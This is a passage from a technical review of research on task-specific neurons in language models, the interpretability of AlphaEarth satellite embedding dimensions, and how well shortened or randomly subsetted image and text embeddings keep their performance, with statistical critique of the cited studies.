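In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared seven tasks, including law, medicine, mathematics and translation, in seven language models. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by its estimated effect on the probability of the correct answer. For each task, they selected the top 0.5% of neurons, so every list for a given model was the same length.

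They also compared the overlap with chance. The probability that a neuron is on seven random lists is 0.005⁷, or about one in 13 quadrillion, so even one such neuron would be surprising. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons on each list were on all seven. Unlike the AlphaEarth counts, this overlap is far larger than random lists would produce. The overlap doesn't necessarily mean the tasks use the same skill, because neurons that are highly active on any text can score well in every task.

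The amount of sharing varied greatly between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, no neuron was on all seven lists, partly because the list for a test of physical common sense barely overlapped with the others. If a neuron must be on every list to count as shared, one unusual task can exclude neurons that all the other tasks have in common.

Onami and colleagues tried lists of 1%, 0.5% and 0.3% of the neurons, and reported that task-specific neurons were clearest at 0.5%. When they switched off the top 1% for one task, performance on all the tasks collapsed. A researcher who chooses the cut-off that gives the clearest specialists will probably overestimate specialisation, unless separate data confirm the result.

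An overlap between tasks can be easy to misread without a comparison with chance. *SelectInfer* (2026) selected the most active 40% of neurons for each task and found an overlap of 24% to 26% between tasks. It concluded that tasks reuse some neurons but also have their own specialised sets. If the overlap is the number of neurons selected for both tasks divided by the number selected for either, two random selections of that size would score 25%, so the result would be no evidence that tasks share more or fewer neurons than chance. If it is the share of one task's neurons that are also selected for the other, random selections would score 40%, and the tasks would overlap less than chance.

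*SelectInfer* divided the prompts within each task into ten groups and repeated the selection for each group. The resulting lists overlapped by 59% to 70%, well above the overlap between tasks, so they do contain consistent information about the task.

This check matters because unstable lists can create false specialists. If a method picks different neurons each time, the lists for two tasks will rarely overlap, and most neurons will appear to serve only one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits, the sets of components a model uses for a task, were much more task-specific when made of single neurons than when made of larger components. But only a small fraction of the neurons recurred across examples of the same task. Larger components can instead make tasks appear to share more than they do, because two tasks can use different parts of the same component. In Llama-3.2-3B,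 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were blocks containing thousands of neurons.

A more informative test is whether similar tasks share more neurons than dissimilar ones. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the overlap for every pair of tasks in six models, then tested whether the tasks form groups and whether the same pairs overlap most in different models. Unstable selection alone would not easily explain agreement between models.

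Researchers could apply both checks to AlphaEarth without new experiments. They could split the experiments for each class into two halves covering different regions, then list the selected dimensions from each half. If the two cropland lists overlapped much more than a cropland list and a grassland list did, the selected dimensions would be consistently connected to cropland. If not, many of the 20 specialists might have that label because of the choice of regions.

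## Other tests of the same satellite embedding

Five other papers from 2026 examine the same 64 dimensions with different labels, places and methods. None retests the land-cover lists directly, but they show how the number of dimensions a classifier needs changes with the task, and what some of the unselected dimensions contain.

### Cropland in Maine

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* trained classifiers to separate cultivated land from all other land in Maine. Its cultivated class, taken from the Cropland Data Layer, is broader than WorldCover's cropland because it includes orchards and other tree crops.

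The study first calculated the standardised mean difference between the two classes on each dimension. Of the 64 dimensions, 31 have a large difference (0.8 or more, by convention), 10 a medium one, 13 a small one and 10 a negligible one. The largest difference is about 2.0.

Even a large difference between two classes on a single dimension is not enough to classify land. If the classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same spread, the best cut-off classifies 65.5% of cases correctly when their means differ by 0.8 standard deviations, and 84.1% when they differ by 2.0.

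The study tested whether each dimension differed between the classes in typical value and in spread. Sixty-one dimensions differed in both, two only in typical value and one only in spread. The study then dropped the three that differed in only one respect, to see whether a shorter embedding would perform as well. These three were not necessarily the least useful, since a dimension can separate two classes well by typical value even if its spread is the same in both.

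Removing the three dimensions lowered a random forest's accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points and that of logistic regression, a linear classifier, from 92.28% to 92.13%. This is weak evidence for the study's general claim that no dimension can be removed without losing accuracy. The test covers only one of the 41,664 possible sets of three. The random forest classified about 21 fewer of the 30,000 test pixels correctly, and the study elsewhere treats changes of up to 0.03 percentage points as noise between runs. The logistic regression result is more convincing, with about 45 fewer pixels classified correctly.

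The labels' error rate is also far larger than the difference in accuracy this test was meant to detect. At 385 random points in one block of southern Maine, the labels matched the consensus of two human interpreters 91.7% of the time. A random forest trained on the labels matched the interpreters 95.3% of the time, so it had avoided some of the labels' errors. A classifier that scores 0.07 points lower against such labels may be no worse at recognising cropland.

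The study's test with principal components supports its conclusion better. Logistic regression reached 90.2% accuracy with the first two components, and accuracy kept rising with more components, to 92.3% with all 64. Even the last components, which carry almost no variance, helped a little.

Two components give 90.2% accuracy, which is 97.7% of the 92.3% reached with all 64. That is just below a 98% threshold and well above a 95% one. A few components are therefore enough for most of the accuracy, but a user who wants all of it needs the full set. Using two components instead of 64 raises errors from 77 to 98 per thousand pixels.

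Calculating even two components requires the whole embedding, because each component is a mixture of all 64 dimensions. In Maine, the first three components account for about 57% of the variance, compared with 11% for the three most variable dimensions. So many dimensions differ between the classes partly because most of the separation lies along a couple of directions, and many dimensions contribute to those directions.

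A single direction does about as well as the two components. The study also classified each pixel by whether its embedding was closer in angle to the average embedding for cultivated land or for other land. This rule depends only on the pixel's position along one direction, the difference between the two averages, and it was right 90.2% of the time.

These results neither confirm nor contradict the count of eight coordinates for cropland. A more direct check would be to train a classifier in Maine on only the eight named dimensions and compare it with classifiers trained on random sets of eight dimensions.

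### Slums in 12 cities

Hou and colleagues tested the embedding on a harder problem, mapping slums in 12 cities in Africa, Latin America and Asia. Their labels come from GRAM, a model that outlines slums in much sharper satellite images. Each ten-metre square of the embedding covers 289 of GRAM's pixels. One task was to predict whether any of those pixels is slum, and the other, density, was to predict how many are. The density score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

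They replaced the 64 dimensions with the first 8, 16, 24 or more principal components and retrained their models for each of 69 combinations of city and year, testing on separate blocks of the city. With 32 components, which carry 98.1% of the variance, the median F1 score of each of the four classifiers was between 98% and 101% of its value with all 64.

Predicting density required more components. With 32 components, the neural network kept 86.6% of its full R², boosted trees kept 85.8% and the random forest kept 77.8%. The fourth model, which was linear, had a negative R² even with all 64 components, so a percentage would be meaningless. The random forest's R² rose sharply when the last eight components were added, although they carry very little variance. An embedding shortened for one task can therefore lose much of its value for a closely related task.

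Whether 32 components pass a 98% threshold for classification depends on how the scores are compared. Hou and colleagues also calculated the drop in the neural network's F1 for each city and year separately, and the median drop was 0.018. That is about 3% of the network's median F1 with all 64 components, 0.538, so 32 components would fail the threshold. Comparing the median scores instead can give a different result because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians.

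The number of components also varied between cities. Cairo needed 16 to reach 95% of its best F1, most cities needed 24 to 32, and Cape Town and Colombo needed at least 48. Only about 1.5% of the pixels in those two cities are slum, and the classifiers worked poorly there, so their counts are the least reliable.

The contrast between classification and density comes partly from the different baselines of their scores. A classifier that labels everything as slum would get an F1 of about 0.19 on data like these, while a model that always predicts the average density gets an R² of 0. If we measure the neural network's F1 from 0.19 instead of 0, the share it kept falls from 98% to about 97%, which is still far more than the models kept for density.

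But the extra components may not contain finer detail about how dense a slum is. The labels are nearly all-or-nothing. Slums cover none of the area in 89.3% of squares, more than nine-tenths in 8.6%, and something in between in only 2.1%. On squares containing some slum, the neural network's predictions were worse in all 12 cities than guessing the average density. Its overall R² therefore came mostly from telling slums apart from other land. The later components improved the density estimates, but the study doesn't show what information they added.

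### What "PC36" refers to

Hou and colleagues also used SHAP to rank the inputs by importance. An input labelled PC36 came first in all four density models and in two of the four classifiers, and second in the other two. The results section and figure captions describe it as a principal component. That would be strange, because components are numbered in order of decreasing variance, so the 36th would carry less than half a percent of the total. Keeping only the first 32 components would also have removed PC36, yet the F1 scores barely changed when they did this.

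This is possible because the two analyses used different training data. The researchers trained on a single year from each city for the test with fewer components, and on all the available years for the SHAP rankings. SHAP also scores a fixed model, whereas in the test they retrained their models for each number of components.

A simpler explanation is that PC36 is one of the original dimensions. According to the methods section, the researchers calculated SHAP values for each AlphaEarth dimension, and the land-cover lists also support this explanation. Three inputs, PC36, PC8 and PC34, were in the top ten for all four classifiers. If these are original dimensions numbered from 0, as in Google's dataset, they should correspond to A37, A09 and A35 in the numbering of Benavides-Martínez and colleagues, which starts at 1. All three are among the five dimensions listed for built-up land, the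 land-cover class that includes slums.

Three randomly drawn dimensions would all be on that list about once in 4,000 draws. If the slum study's labels start at 1 instead, only PC8 is on the list.

If this reading is right, there is no conflict, because the first 32 components are mixtures of all 64 dimensions and so still include information from this one. The match would also be good independent evidence for part of the built-up list, since the two studies used different labels, places and importance scores. It would also support the assumption that the numbering used by Benavides-Martínez and colleagues differs from Google's only by one.

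### Testing on separate land

A random split places test pixels next to similar training pixels, which inflates scores. In the slum study, the neural network's F1 fell the most of the four classifiers, from 0.763 to 0.538, when it was tested on separate blocks. The other three lost between 0.11 and 0.13. For density, the R² of the tree-based models fell by about 0.39.

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues do not mention separating their training and test examples spatially, so their baseline scores are probably higher than a classifier would achieve on new land. The effect on their dimension counts is harder to predict, because the subset's score changes along with the baseline.

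Suppose the full embedding scores 0.763 with a random split and a subset of its dimensions scores 0.750. The subset passes because it keeps 98.3% of the baseline. On separate land the baseline is 0.538, so the subset needs 0.527 to pass. If the omitted dimensions mainly helped the classifier memorise neighbourhoods, the subset might score 0.540, and an even smaller one might be enough. If they helped it classify unfamiliar neighbourhoods, the subset might score 0.500 and fail. For slum classification, Hou and colleagues reached the same conclusion about 32 components with both kinds of split, but this may not hold for other classes or for subsets of the original dimensions.

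The gap between random and spatial tests depends heavily on the task. *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* predicted 26 environmental variables across the mainland United States. Testing on separate blocks of two degrees latitude by two degrees longitude lowered its neural network's R² by only 0.017 on average. The largest drop was 0.083, for runoff. One likely reason for the small gap is that temperature and elevation relate to the embedding similarly across the country, while slums in one part of a city can look very different from those in another.

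Overall accuracy can also hide a drop in how much cultivated land a classifier finds. In Maine, the random forest was 93.75% accurate on test patches scattered across the state's farmland and 93.3% accurate on a separate block in the south, but the share of cultivated land it found fell from 86.2% to 74.1%. A classifier using a subset of the dimensions could miss even more cultivated land and still pass an accuracy threshold. The Maine tests that removed dimensions can't show whether this happens, because they used a random split.

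A change of year seems to matter much less than a change of place. A random forest trained on Maine's 2023 embeddings was between 92.5% and 93.8% accurate in every year from 2018 to 2023. For slums, training on several years from the same city raised the neural network's F1 on separate blocks from 0.538 to 0.616, while training on other cities gave 0.500. A subset of dimensions chosen in one year will probably work in other years at the same location, but anyone using it elsewhere should test it there first.

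### How many dimensions the embedding effectively has

The participation ratio of 13.3 that Rahman and colleagues reported describes how the embeddings vary across the whole mainland United States. They also used the distances between each embedding and its nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the embeddings vary in locally.

If points fill a space of d dimensions evenly, the number within a distance r of any point is proportional to rᵈ. In ten dimensions, doubling the distance takes in about 1,000 times as many neighbours, so most of the neighbours lie near the outer edge. Let r₁ be the distance to the nearest neighbour, r₂ the distance to the next and so on, up to the kth. The estimate is

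d = (k − 1) / [ln(rₖ/r₁) + ln(rₖ/r₂) + … + ln(rₖ/rₖ₋₁)].

The average estimate was 10.4 with 20 neighbours and 9.3 with 100. Estimates were lowest on the Great Plains, where the land is fairly uniform, and highest along mountain fronts and boundaries between ecosystem types.

The figures 13 and 10 describe how the embeddings vary in general, and they count directions rather than coordinates. Neither is the number of dimensions a classifier needs, because a class may depend on a direction in which the embeddings vary very little. In Maine, 22 components carried 95% of the variance, yet accuracy kept rising as more were added.

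The correlations between dimensions seem at first to suggest less redundancy than this. Rahman and colleagues found that only 47 of the 2,016 pairs of dimensions have a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* concludes from this that the embedding is only moderately redundant and that most dimensions carry variation that other dimensions don't duplicate.

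But many weak correlations can add up. If all 64 dimensions had the same variance, the participation ratio would be

64 / (1 + 63 × average squared correlation).

A ratio of 13.3 then requires an average squared correlation of only 0.06, or a typical correlation of about 0.25. A dimension can even be completely redundant without correlating strongly with any other. For example, the sum of ten independent dimensions with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.32 with each of them, but the ten together determine it exactly. Predicting each dimension from the other 63 would measure this kind of redundancy, which pairwise correlations miss.

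Rahman and colleagues also measured how much the direction that best predicts a property changes with location. They trained one linear probe to predict rainfall across the whole country, then separate probes on the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 500 embeddings. The average cosine similarity between the local and national directions was 0.14 for rainfall and 0.36 for elevation. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and unrelated directions average about 0.10.

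Part of this change could be noise, because 100 examples are barely enough to determine a probe's 64 weights. Repeating the local probes with different examples from the same neighbourhood would show how much of the change is noise.

### Single dimensions and physical properties

The study of 26 environmental variables found that 34 of the 64 dimensions have a correlation stronger than 0.5 with at least one of them, and six have a correlation stronger than 0.7. Random forests given all 64 dimensions did much better than any single dimension, with an R² above 0.9 for 12 of the 26 variables.

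In *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on farmland in Morocco. They used satellite images from 36 months to calculate properties such as greenness and moisture, then tried to predict these from the embedding with a linear probe and a random forest. For averages over the whole period, the linear probe did better than the random forest on 30 of the 32 properties whose results they considered reliable. Most of this information is therefore available from weighted sums of the dimensions.

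The table compares single dimensions with the whole embedding. The correlations are rank correlations. Squaring one roughly gives the share of the variation that a single dimension accounts for, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half.

The table also shows which land-cover lists include each dimension. The Maine, Moroccan and two American studies use Google's numbering, which starts at A00. The second-to-last column applies if Benavides-Martínez and colleagues' numbers are one higher than Google's, and the last column applies if they match.

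| Property | Dimension | Correlation | R² with all 64 | Lists if numbers differ by one | Lists if numbers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual rainfall, US | A57 | 0.78 | 0.83 | None | Moss |
| Daytime surface temperature, US | A40 | 0.78 | 0.96 | Grassland | Grassland, shrubland |
| Tree cover, US | A26 | −0.74 | 0.93 | Mangroves | Shrubland |
| Greenness, US | A48 | 0.73 | 0.94 | None | None |
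| Short-wave infrared, Morocco | A30 | 0.58 to 0.67 | 0.93 | None | None |
| Moisture, Morocco | A38 | −0.72 | 0.93 | None | None |
| Greenness, Morocco | A49 | 0.73 | 0.91 | Cropland | None |
| Radar reflection, Morocco | A25 | 0.71 | 0.92 | Shrubland | Wetland |

A30, A38 and A48 do not appear in any minimal subset under either numbering, although infrared light, moisture and greenness all help distinguish types of land cover. A26 is strongly related to tree cover in the United States but is not on the tree-cover list under either numbering.

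The numbering matters for other dimensions. A49 is a cropland specialist if the numbers differ by one, and unselected if they match. Anyone with access to Google's data could settle this by checking which of its dimensions best separate water from land. If the numbers differ by one, A61 and A63 should do well, because the list for water contains A62 and A64.

The minimal subsets may omit dimensions like A30 and A38 because other dimensions provide the same information. The comparison in the table is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because a probe that receives all 64 dimensions may still rely on A38. Removing A38 and retraining the probe would be a better test.

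Another explanation is geographic. The correlations were calculated across a whole country, while Benavides-Martínez and colleagues trained each classifier within one region. A dimension that distinguishes the wet east of the United States from the dry west may be nearly constant within a single valley, so it would not help a classifier there tell grassland from shrubland. Calculating the correlations separately within each region would show how much of the relationship remains.

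A strong correlation also doesn't mean that a classifier relies on a dimension. The study of 26 environmental variables matched each dimension to a variable in two ways, by strongest correlation and by highest permutation importance. The two methods agreed for 11 of the 64 dimensions, more than the two or three expected from random matching, but disagreed for the other 53.

In Morocco, the most important dimensions for telling crops, trees and bare soil apart were A56, A54 and A52. None is among the dimensions El Moussaoui and colleagues picked out for correlating with physical properties, and none is on the cropland list under either numbering. The Moroccan classifier had to separate four classes from each other, rather than one class from everything else, so it could be expected to use different dimensions. El Moussaoui and colleagues warn against giving any single dimension a physical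 meaning based on its correlations.

They also found that even the full embedding seems to lack some seasonal information. Their probes predicted average conditions with a median R² of about 0.90, but their median R² for the month in which each property peaked was only 0.20. The test's design may explain part of this gap, because the peak could fall anywhere in a 36-month period, while an AlphaEarth embedding summarises a single year. The classification results also suggest that some seasonal detail is missing. With the best of three classifiers, accuracy in identifying a field's land-cover class was 90.2% using the embedding and 94.4% using the monthly satellite measurements themselves.

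## Random subsets and shortened embeddings

A ranked subset of dimensions is special only if it does better than a random subset of the same size. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues didn't make this comparison for AlphaEarth, but other researchers have made it for dozens of image and text models. Random subsets often do surprisingly well, especially in long embeddings and on classification tasks with few classes.

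### Random neurons in image networks

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues tested random subsets of neurons in 30 image networks. They took the layer just before each network's output, drew five random subsets of each size and trained a linear probe on each subset. Their measure of redundancy is

redundancy = 1 − f/d,

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number at which the average random subset meets the retention threshold. A redundancy of 0.9 means that a random tenth of the layer is enough.

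One of the networks was ResNet50, a common image-recognition model with 2,048 neurons in this layer. It was trained on ImageNet, and the new task was CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. With a random 20% of the neurons, a probe came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with all of them, and the results varied little between draws. If we randomly divided the layer into five separate groups of this size, each would do about as well on average, so no single neuron is necessary for this level of accuracy.

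The share of neurons needed depends heavily on the task. The table uses a threshold of 90%.

| Network | Neurons | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | Pets (37 classes) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

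Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more neurons. But recognising 37 breeds of pet took no more neurons than CIFAR10's ten classes, probably because ImageNet already includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. Percentages can also make long layers look more redundant than they are. VGG16 needed 5% of its neurons for CIFAR10 and ResNet50 needed 10%, but both come to about 205 neurons.

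The number of neurons a network needs also depends on how it was trained. A ResNet50 trained on images altered to mislead it needed fewer neurons than the standard version, and so did networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Two methods that discourage neurons from depending on each other made almost no difference: dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and a penalty on correlations between neurons.

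To find out why random subsets work, the researchers compared k random neurons with the first k principal components of the same layer. The components did better when k was below about 20% of the layer's neurons, but above that the two were nearly equal. A large enough random subset therefore captures most of the variation that any k directions could.

Projecting the layer onto k random directions worked much worse than keeping k random neurons. A random projection gives a probe the same information as rotating the layer at random and keeping k coordinates. The gap suggests that this layer's own axes are better than arbitrary ones, although differences in scale could also have affected how well the probes trained.

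Redundancy also depends on the width of the layer. Nanda and colleagues tested versions of ResNet50 trained with narrower final layers and found less redundancy in the narrower layers. When the layer had eight neurons, a probe needed more than 90% of them, and therefore all eight, to come close to full accuracy. Results from layers with thousands of neurons may therefore not apply to a 64-dimensional embedding like AlphaEarth's.

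As the researchers removed neurons, most of the loss in accuracy was also concentrated in a few classes, and the probes predicted the same few labels more and more often. As with AlphaEarth's regional averages, a small drop in overall accuracy can hide a large one for a single class.

### Random halves of text embeddings

*Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) found similar behavior in text embeddings. It tested six text encoders, the models that turn text into embeddings, on 12 classification tasks and 14 retrieval tasks. In retrieval, a program ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to the embedding of a search query, and the score is higher when relevant documents are near the top. There is usually no classifier to retrain, so removing dimensions changes the ranking directly.

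For each encoder, the researchers removed a random half of the dimensions in each of ten runs and averaged the results. They also used principal components to halve the length of the embeddings. The table shows the percentage of full performance that each method kept.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Retrieval, random half | Retrieval, components | Classification, random half | Classification, components |
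|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Contriever | 768 | 87.3 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 95.9 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6 | 100.6 | 98.2 | 100.4 |
| MiniLM | 384 | 94.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 95.9 | 100.2 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

Takeshita and colleagues summarise the loss as less than 10%, which is true of every result except Contriever's on retrieval, where it was 12.7%. With a 98% threshold, a random half of the coordinates passes only for E5-Mistral, whereas the principal components pass for all six encoders on classification. Half as many directions are therefore enough for classification, although a random half of the coordinates usually falls slightly short.

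These results don't prove that the embeddings contain the same information several times. In the earlier example of a class difference spread evenly over 64 axes, no coordinate repeated another, yet half of the coordinates were enough to keep 94% of the baseline accuracy, close to what the text encoders kept.

### Three explanations for the small loss

Takeshita and colleagues tested three possible reasons why so little performance is lost:

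- The embeddings might crowd into a narrow cone, leaving most of the space unused.
- The dimensions might be correlated, so that those left behind can replace those removed.
- A few outlier dimensions with extreme values might determine performance, so that most random removals would miss them.

For the first two, they trained the language models BERT and T5 to produce embeddings and saved copies at intervals. As training continued, the embeddings spread out and their dimensions became less correlated, but embeddings cut to half their length kept about the same share of the full-length embeddings' performance throughout. The small differences between copies had no consistent pattern. A higher average correlation between dimensions went with slightly better retention in T5 and slightly worse retention in BERT.

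This is weak evidence against redundancy, because the average correlation between T5's dimensions stayed close to 0.09 in all the copies. Weak correlations can also add up, as in AlphaEarth. If a 768-dimensional embedding had an average correlation of 0.09 and equal variance in every dimension, its participation ratio would be at most about 106. The experiment shows that small changes in correlation don't predict how well a shortened embedding performs, but correlation could still be part of why shortening works.

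The evidence against the outlier explanation is more direct. The encoders had between 1 and 32 outlier dimensions each, and for five of the six, removing them had about the same effect as removing the same number of other dimensions. The exception was E5-Mistral, whose retrieval score was 0.651 without its 32 outliers and averaged 0.626 without 32 other dimensions.

### Dimensions that lower performance

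Takeshita and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time and found many whose removal improved the score, which they call degrading dimensions. On classification, 430 of E5-large's 1,024 dimensions were degrading. On retrieval, the share ranged from 27% for Sentence-T5 to 77% for MPNet. They argue that removing a random subset takes out both helpful and harmful dimensions, so the effects partly cancel out.

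Most of the individual effects are tiny, however. E5-large's average classification score stayed between about 0.7140 and 0.7146 whichever dimension the researchers removed. If removing a dimension had no real effect, about half of the removals would look like improvements by chance. The share could also be well above or below half, because the researchers compared every removal with the same full-length score. If that score was low by chance on the test examples, most removals would seem to help.

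Removing only the degrading dimensions raised Sentence-T5's retrieval performance above that of its full embedding. Contriever's performance still declined, but more slowly than when dimensions were removed from the end. Removing only the helpful dimensions made performance drop quickly. But the researchers don't describe choosing the dimensions on one set of examples and testing on another. If they used the same examples for both, removing a group of dimensions that looked harmful only by chance would also appear to improve the score.

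A dimension that harmed performance in general should be degrading on many datasets. No dimension in any encoder was degrading on all 13 retrieval datasets. More than 20% of MPNet's dimensions were degrading on five of them, which the researchers consider a sign that some of the harm is shared. But suppose each dataset labelled a random 40% of the dimensions as degrading, with no connection between datasets. The share of dimensions with that label on exactly five of the 13 would be

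13!/(5! × 8!) × 0.4⁵ × 0.6⁸ = 22%.

The overlap is therefore about what chance could produce. A better test would compare the whole distribution with chance, using the actual share of degrading dimensions on each dataset.

The best evidence for harmful dimensions comes from E5-Mistral, where 19 of the 4,096 dimensions lowered the retrieval score far more than the rest. Twelve of the 19 were also outliers. It makes sense that outliers would hurt retrieval, because a dimension with a large value for every text makes all texts look similar. A similarity score has no trained weights to reduce this effect, but a retrained classifier can learn to ignore the dimension.

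### Halving a language model's last layer

Takeshita and colleagues also removed either the first or the second half of the last hidden layer in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which use this layer to score every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They removed the matching output weights too, and did not retrain the models.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.009 without the first half of the embedding and to 0.014 without the last half. Qwen's fell from 0.766 to between 0.011 and 0.045. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.681 to between 0.580 and 0.586, while Qwen's fell by only about 0.01.

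One likely reason for the difference is that mistakes accumulate in a written solution. For MMLU, the model only needs to score the right option higher than three others. A mathematics solution requires many tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. If halving the layer caused a fatal mistake at 5% of the tokens, a 100-token solution would remain correct only 0.6% of the time.

The scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, are not evidence that the halved models can still read and answer questions. All four halved models scored exactly 50.07%, which is also the share of questions in the test that have no answer, so a model that never found an answer would get the same score. The full Llama model scored 51.87%, and the full Qwen model barely did better than the halved ones, at 50.12%.

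Retraining the output weights might recover some of the lost performance, so the mathematics results don't prove that either half lacks the necessary information.

### Why classification needs fewer dimensions than retrieval

Some recent encoders take an instruction along with each text, such as a request to classify the sentiment of a film review. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) reports that one of these encoders, gte-Qwen2, classifies well with only eight of its 3,584 dimensions. Its average score over five tasks was 87.15 with all the dimensions, 85.73 with the first eight and 85.42 with a random eight. Both subsets kept more than 98% of the full score, though the random one barely did. However, the encoder's retrieval score fell from 69.22 to about 5 with eight dimensions.

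Tsukagoshi and Sasano tested 13 lengths between 2 and 1,024. The table shows the shortest length that reached 98% of gte-Qwen2's full score for each kind of task.

| Task | First dimensions | Random dimensions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 8 | 8 | 256 |
| Clustering | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| Judging similarity of meaning | 512 | 256 | 128 |
| Retrieval | 768 | 768 | 512 |

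The count of 256 principal components for classification is an extreme example of how much a threshold can matter. Two components already gave 97.4% of the full score, and further components added very little, so a 97% threshold would reduce the count to two.

The instruction is probably a major reason eight dimensions are enough. It specifies the classification task before the encoder processes the text, so the encoder can do much of the classifying and put the result in the embedding. Four of the five tasks also have only two classes. E5-large receives no such instruction, and its score fell steadily as its embeddings were shortened. With all 1,024 dimensions it scored 75.69, slightly less than gte-Qwen2 scored with only its first two dimensions. AlphaEarth computes its embeddings without information about which class a user will look for, so they are unlikely to be this redundant for any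 one class.

To measure redundancy, Tsukagoshi and Sasano gave the encoders 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions. They estimated how many directions the embeddings vary in locally and scored how evenly the embeddings spread over the whole space. For gte-Qwen2, the local estimate was 22 directions with classification instructions and 32 to 36 with retrieval instructions. The evenness score was about 15 times as high with retrieval instructions. So the instruction can change how redundant an encoder's embeddings of the same texts are.

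These measures don't predict how many dimensions a task needs, though. With clustering instructions, the local estimate was 11 directions, half the estimate for classification, but clustering needed eight times as many dimensions as classification.

An embedding can also be shortened by storing each number with fewer bits. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026) combines this with cutting dimensions, reducing each gte-Qwen2 embedding from 114,688 bits to eight. With two directions kept at four bits each, classification reached 99.5% of its full score. Each direction was a mixture of all the original dimensions. With the first eight coordinates kept at one bit each, classification reached 93.2%.

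With the same eight bits, the best retrieval result was only 5.9% of the full score. Eight bits can represent 256 values, which is enough to distinguish two classes. But in a collection of 100,000 documents, about 390 would share each value on average, and a search program couldn't rank those documents against each other. Retrieval reached 52.1% of the full score with 0.1% of the original storage and 96.0% with 1%. Kisako and colleagues report the best combination of length and bits for each storage limit, so a combination chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

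Shortening embeddings can change which texts are close together without changing how a classifier labels them. *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan, 2026) reduced MiniLM's 384-dimensional embeddings of film-review sentences to 64 principal components. On average, about five of each sentence's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest afterwards. Yet at most 7.2% of a sentiment classifier's predictions changed in any group of sentences. Retrieval depends on the order of a sentence's neighbours, but that order can change without moving the sentence across the classifier's boundary.

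The averages again hide large differences between queries. When Loganathan and colleagues reduced embeddings to 32 components for a search test on scientific claims, queries with few close matches lost more performance than those with many. They didn't find this pattern in a medical search test, so it may not be general. Testing unusual queries separately would show whether they are affected in a particular application.

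### Training an embedding to be shortened

Matryoshka representation learning, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains a model so that users can shorten its embeddings by keeping only the first dimensions. During ordinary training, a loss function measures how badly the model does with the whole embedding. Matryoshka training also applies the loss to shorter versions and adds up the results:

total loss = c₁ × L(first 64) + c₂ × L(first 128) + … + c₅ × L(all 768),

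where L is the loss for each length and the weights c₁ to c₅ set how much each length matters. The first 64 dimensions affect all five terms, while the last 256 affect only one. The model therefore has a reason to put the most widely useful information first. Kusupati and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, and several leading text encoders now use it.

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, tested whether the extra training is worthwhile by comparing encoders with and without it on 24 retrieval and classification tasks. They first tested eight public encoders, four of each kind, and found no consistent advantage for Matryoshka training, but these encoders also differed in size, design and training data.

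Takeshita and colleagues then trained five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they used Matryoshka training. The ordinary encoders did better in almost every case until about 80% of the dimensions were removed, which leaves about 150 dimensions of a 768-dimensional embedding. Beyond that point the Matryoshka encoders did better, and their advantage grew as the embeddings became shorter. The researchers suggest that the extra constraints of Matryoshka training may slightly reduce performance on longer embeddings.

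The researchers call their method random truncation, but they always removed the last dimensions. For an ordinary encoder this should make little difference, because the order of the dimensions has no special role in its training. The experiments with gte-Qwen2 support this, since the first dimensions and random ones did about equally well at most lengths. In a Matryoshka encoder, the first dimensions are special by design. They also vary more from text to text than the later ones, which suggests that they hold more information.

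Even so, random subsets of a Matryoshka model can work well. Nanda and colleagues found that, in a ResNet50 trained this way, random neurons from the whole layer quickly came close to full accuracy as more were included. The model's first few neurons did better than the same number of random neurons from ordinary networks, but the gap closed as the subsets grew. Matryoshka training therefore helps most when a user wants a very short embedding.

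The length of the original embedding can matter more than the type of training. Kisako and colleagues cut embeddings to 1% of their original storage by keeping only the first dimensions. gte-Qwen2, which had no Matryoshka training, retained 96.0% of its retrieval performance. Two Matryoshka encoders, Qwen3-Embedding and Nomic, retained 95.1% and 66.0%. Nomic's full embedding has only 768 dimensions, so 1% of its storage is 245 bits, compared with 1,146 for gte-Qwen2.

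### Choosing the length before training

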